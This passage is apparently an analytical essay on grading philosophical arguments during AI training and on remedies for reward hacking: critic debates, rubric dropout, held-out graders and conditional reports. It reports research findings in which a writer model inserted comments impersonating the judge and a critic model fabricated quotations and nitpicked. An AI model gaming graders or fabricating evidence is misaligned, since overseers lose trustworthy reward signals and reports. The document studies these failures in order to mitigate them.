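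A grade meant only to measure reasoning can rightly give equal marks to essays with opposing conclusions. Valid arguments exist both for and against the permissibility of killing pigs, so a validity grader should pass both. If it regularly passed one side and failed the other, the likely explanations would be that the writer model argues better for one side or that the grader has a content effect. Reading the essays and looking for countermodels would show which. It would be a mistake to present the grade as support for the conclusion, for instance by telling readers that an essay defending meat-eating "scored 100%".

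When a grade covers premises, giving equal marks to opposing arguments can expose an error. If two valid arguments reach contradictory conclusions, their premises can't all be true. Adams showed that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' improbabilities. The improbabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, so those of all the premises on both sides must add up to at least 1. If each argument has three premises, the average probability of the six can't be higher than about 0.83. A grader who gives each a probability of 0.95 has therefore made a mistake, and people can agree on that whichever conclusion they accept. They still have to argue about which premises deserve lower marks.

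### Paying a critic to find bad premises

If nobody examines the premises during training, a developer can reward another model for examining them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in August 2026, tested this in mathematics. The same model solved a problem as the writer, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The writer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

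Without a critic, the writer learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at about 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model rewarded by an answer checker. Accuracy with a critic then stayed near its peak. This is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

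The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which would be useful in grading philosophy. It also learned to nitpick, such as by objecting that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. It often conceded at the start of training but rarely by the end, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. In early trials with no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer.

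Nitpicking would probably be a bigger problem in philosophy than in mathematics, because a correct mathematical solution has no real error to find, but someone can question almost any moral premise. A critic could learn one objection, such as "this relies on intuition", and use it against every essay. Developers could withhold the reward for objections that would apply equally well to the opposite conclusion, and a program could catch invented quotations, but someone would still have to judge the remaining objections.

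Drucker and Mahowald provide more direct evidence about critics in philosophy, though they didn't train any. One model proposed a counterexample to a definition, another revised the definition, and so on. Some counterexamples were good, such as when a model challenged the definition of a game as an activity done for fun by describing a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. But on the 60 counterexamples that people also rated, the human raters accepted an average of 32%, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. A critic trained with that judge would be rewarded for many objections that most philosophers would reject.

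The writer may also make its premises worse by answering bad objections. Over 50 rounds with a mixture of models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Claude's ratings of accuracy stopped improving after two rounds, and the share of counterexamples it accepted fell from 48% to 9%. One or two rounds of criticism may therefore help, but long exchanges could produce premises so full of exceptions that readers can't test them.

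Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest when a critic is useful. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, without training them. The critic helped in three pairs, where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. It made no difference in the other two. Before training, a developer could plant premise faults in arguments and test the critic and the judge on them separately. If the critic finds no more faults than the judge, it probably won't help.

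### Omitting criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout*, by researchers at Scale AI and several universities, proposes a remedy that needs fewer resources. At each training step, a program randomly leaves out some of the rubric's criteria when it calculates the reward. It applies the same criteria to all the model's answers to a question at that step, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore raises the reward only some of the time.

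The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions and had a stronger grader assess them on different questions. Late in training, the largest model averaged 50.4% on science with all the criteria in place and 57.4% with about half of them left out. In medicine the average rose only from 28.2% to 30.1%. The best scores during training were similar in both cases, so leaving criteria out mainly slowed the later decline. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none. Each result comes from a single training run.

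This method can't make up for a rubric with no criterion for premises. Even when there is one, omitting criteria could encourage bridging premises. Suppose a rubric covers validity, consistency, attribution and premises, and the program omits one at random at each step. It omits premises in a quarter of steps, and in those steps a bridging premise raises the score without a penalty.

In their second version, the researchers grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together, because near-copies of an omitted criterion can go on rewarding the same trick. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of omission, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Grouping them improved the results further. A developer could group validity and premises for a different reason, so that the model never earns credit for validity at a step when nobody scores its premises.

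### Keeping a grader out of training

A model can't learn to tailor its answers to a grader that has no effect on its reward, so a decline in that grader's scores can be a warning. In *Rubric Dropout*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers every 20 steps, alongside the cheaper grader used for training. In medicine, Sonnet's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's rose to 72%. Strictness alone would lower Sonnet's scores throughout, but wouldn't make them fall while the training grader's rose.

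Both of these graders used a rubric, so both could miss a fault that the rubric didn't cover. A holistic grader, which judges the whole essay without seeing the rubric, would be better for detecting displaced faults. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, such judges preferred the untrained model's answers even though the trained model scored higher on the rubric.

The warning works only if the independent grader detects bad premises. If it rates "Whatever is natural has a purpose" as highly as the training grader does, both scores will rise together. The independent grader also becomes less independent each time it is used to choose between models. A developer who trains thirty versions and keeps the one it scores highest is selecting for its mistakes, though much more weakly than training would. Philosophers should therefore audit the chosen version as well. The check may also be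 too expensive, with Claude costing at least 20 times as much per word as the training grader.

### Restricting the premises

A developer might limit an essay to, say, four premises. A writer would then have less room for bridging premises, and readers would have fewer claims to check. No experiment seems to have tested this on philosophical arguments, and writers could easily get round the limit, for example by joining four doubtful claims with "and" to make one premise. The limit would also penalise careful writers who state every assumption. Ten premises with probabilities of 0.98 guarantee their conclusion a probability of at least 0.8, while three with probabilities of 0.9 guarantee only 0.7. If a grader can estimate these probabilities, rewarding a higher guaranteed minimum makes more sense than counting premises.

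Making the writer set out its argument in numbered steps isn't enough either. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a writer that had to number its steps reached a lower peak accuracy than one that didn't, and then got worse quickly.

A stricter rule would allow only premises that an opponent of the conclusion grants. This would exclude a bridging premise, because an opponent who accepts the other premises will reject it. But an opponent who sees that an argument is valid has to reject one of its premises or accept the conclusion. A model playing the opponent would learn to reject whichever premise the argument needs, much as the critic in the debate experiment learned not to concede.

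The opponent should therefore commit to premises before seeing the argument, choosing them from a list that also includes claims useful to the other side. If the writer then derives its conclusion from premises the opponent has accepted, it has shown, in a way both sides can check, that the opponent's views are inconsistent. The conclusion may still be false, since both sides may share a false premise. The rule would also exclude good arguments from new or unpopular premises. Singer might have had to drop his principle, since many of the people he wanted to persuade would not have accepted it.

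### Reporting only the conditional

The most modest remedy is for the grader to report only that if an essay's premises are true, its conclusion is too, rather than certify the conclusion itself. For a valid argument, that report is correct however bad the premises are. The report on Essay X, for example, would be "If we have obligations only to people we have made agreements with, and the affluent have made no agreement with famine victims, then the affluent owe them nothing." Few readers would mistake this for a proof that the affluent owe famine victims nothing.

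A conditional report protects readers, but it doesn't change the reward, so a model could still learn to use bridging premises. Some reports would then be trivial, such as "If P is true, and if P implies C, then C is true", which holds for any P and C. The grader should print every premise in full and flag those that mention the conclusion, so that readers can spot trivial reports. People who pass the report on may also leave out the "if".

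The grader can make the condition harder to ignore by restating the result as "anyone who denies the conclusion must reject at least one of these premises." Someone who is sure that the affluent owe famine victims something can then use that belief to reject at least one of Essay X's premises, as Moore did with the sceptic's argument.
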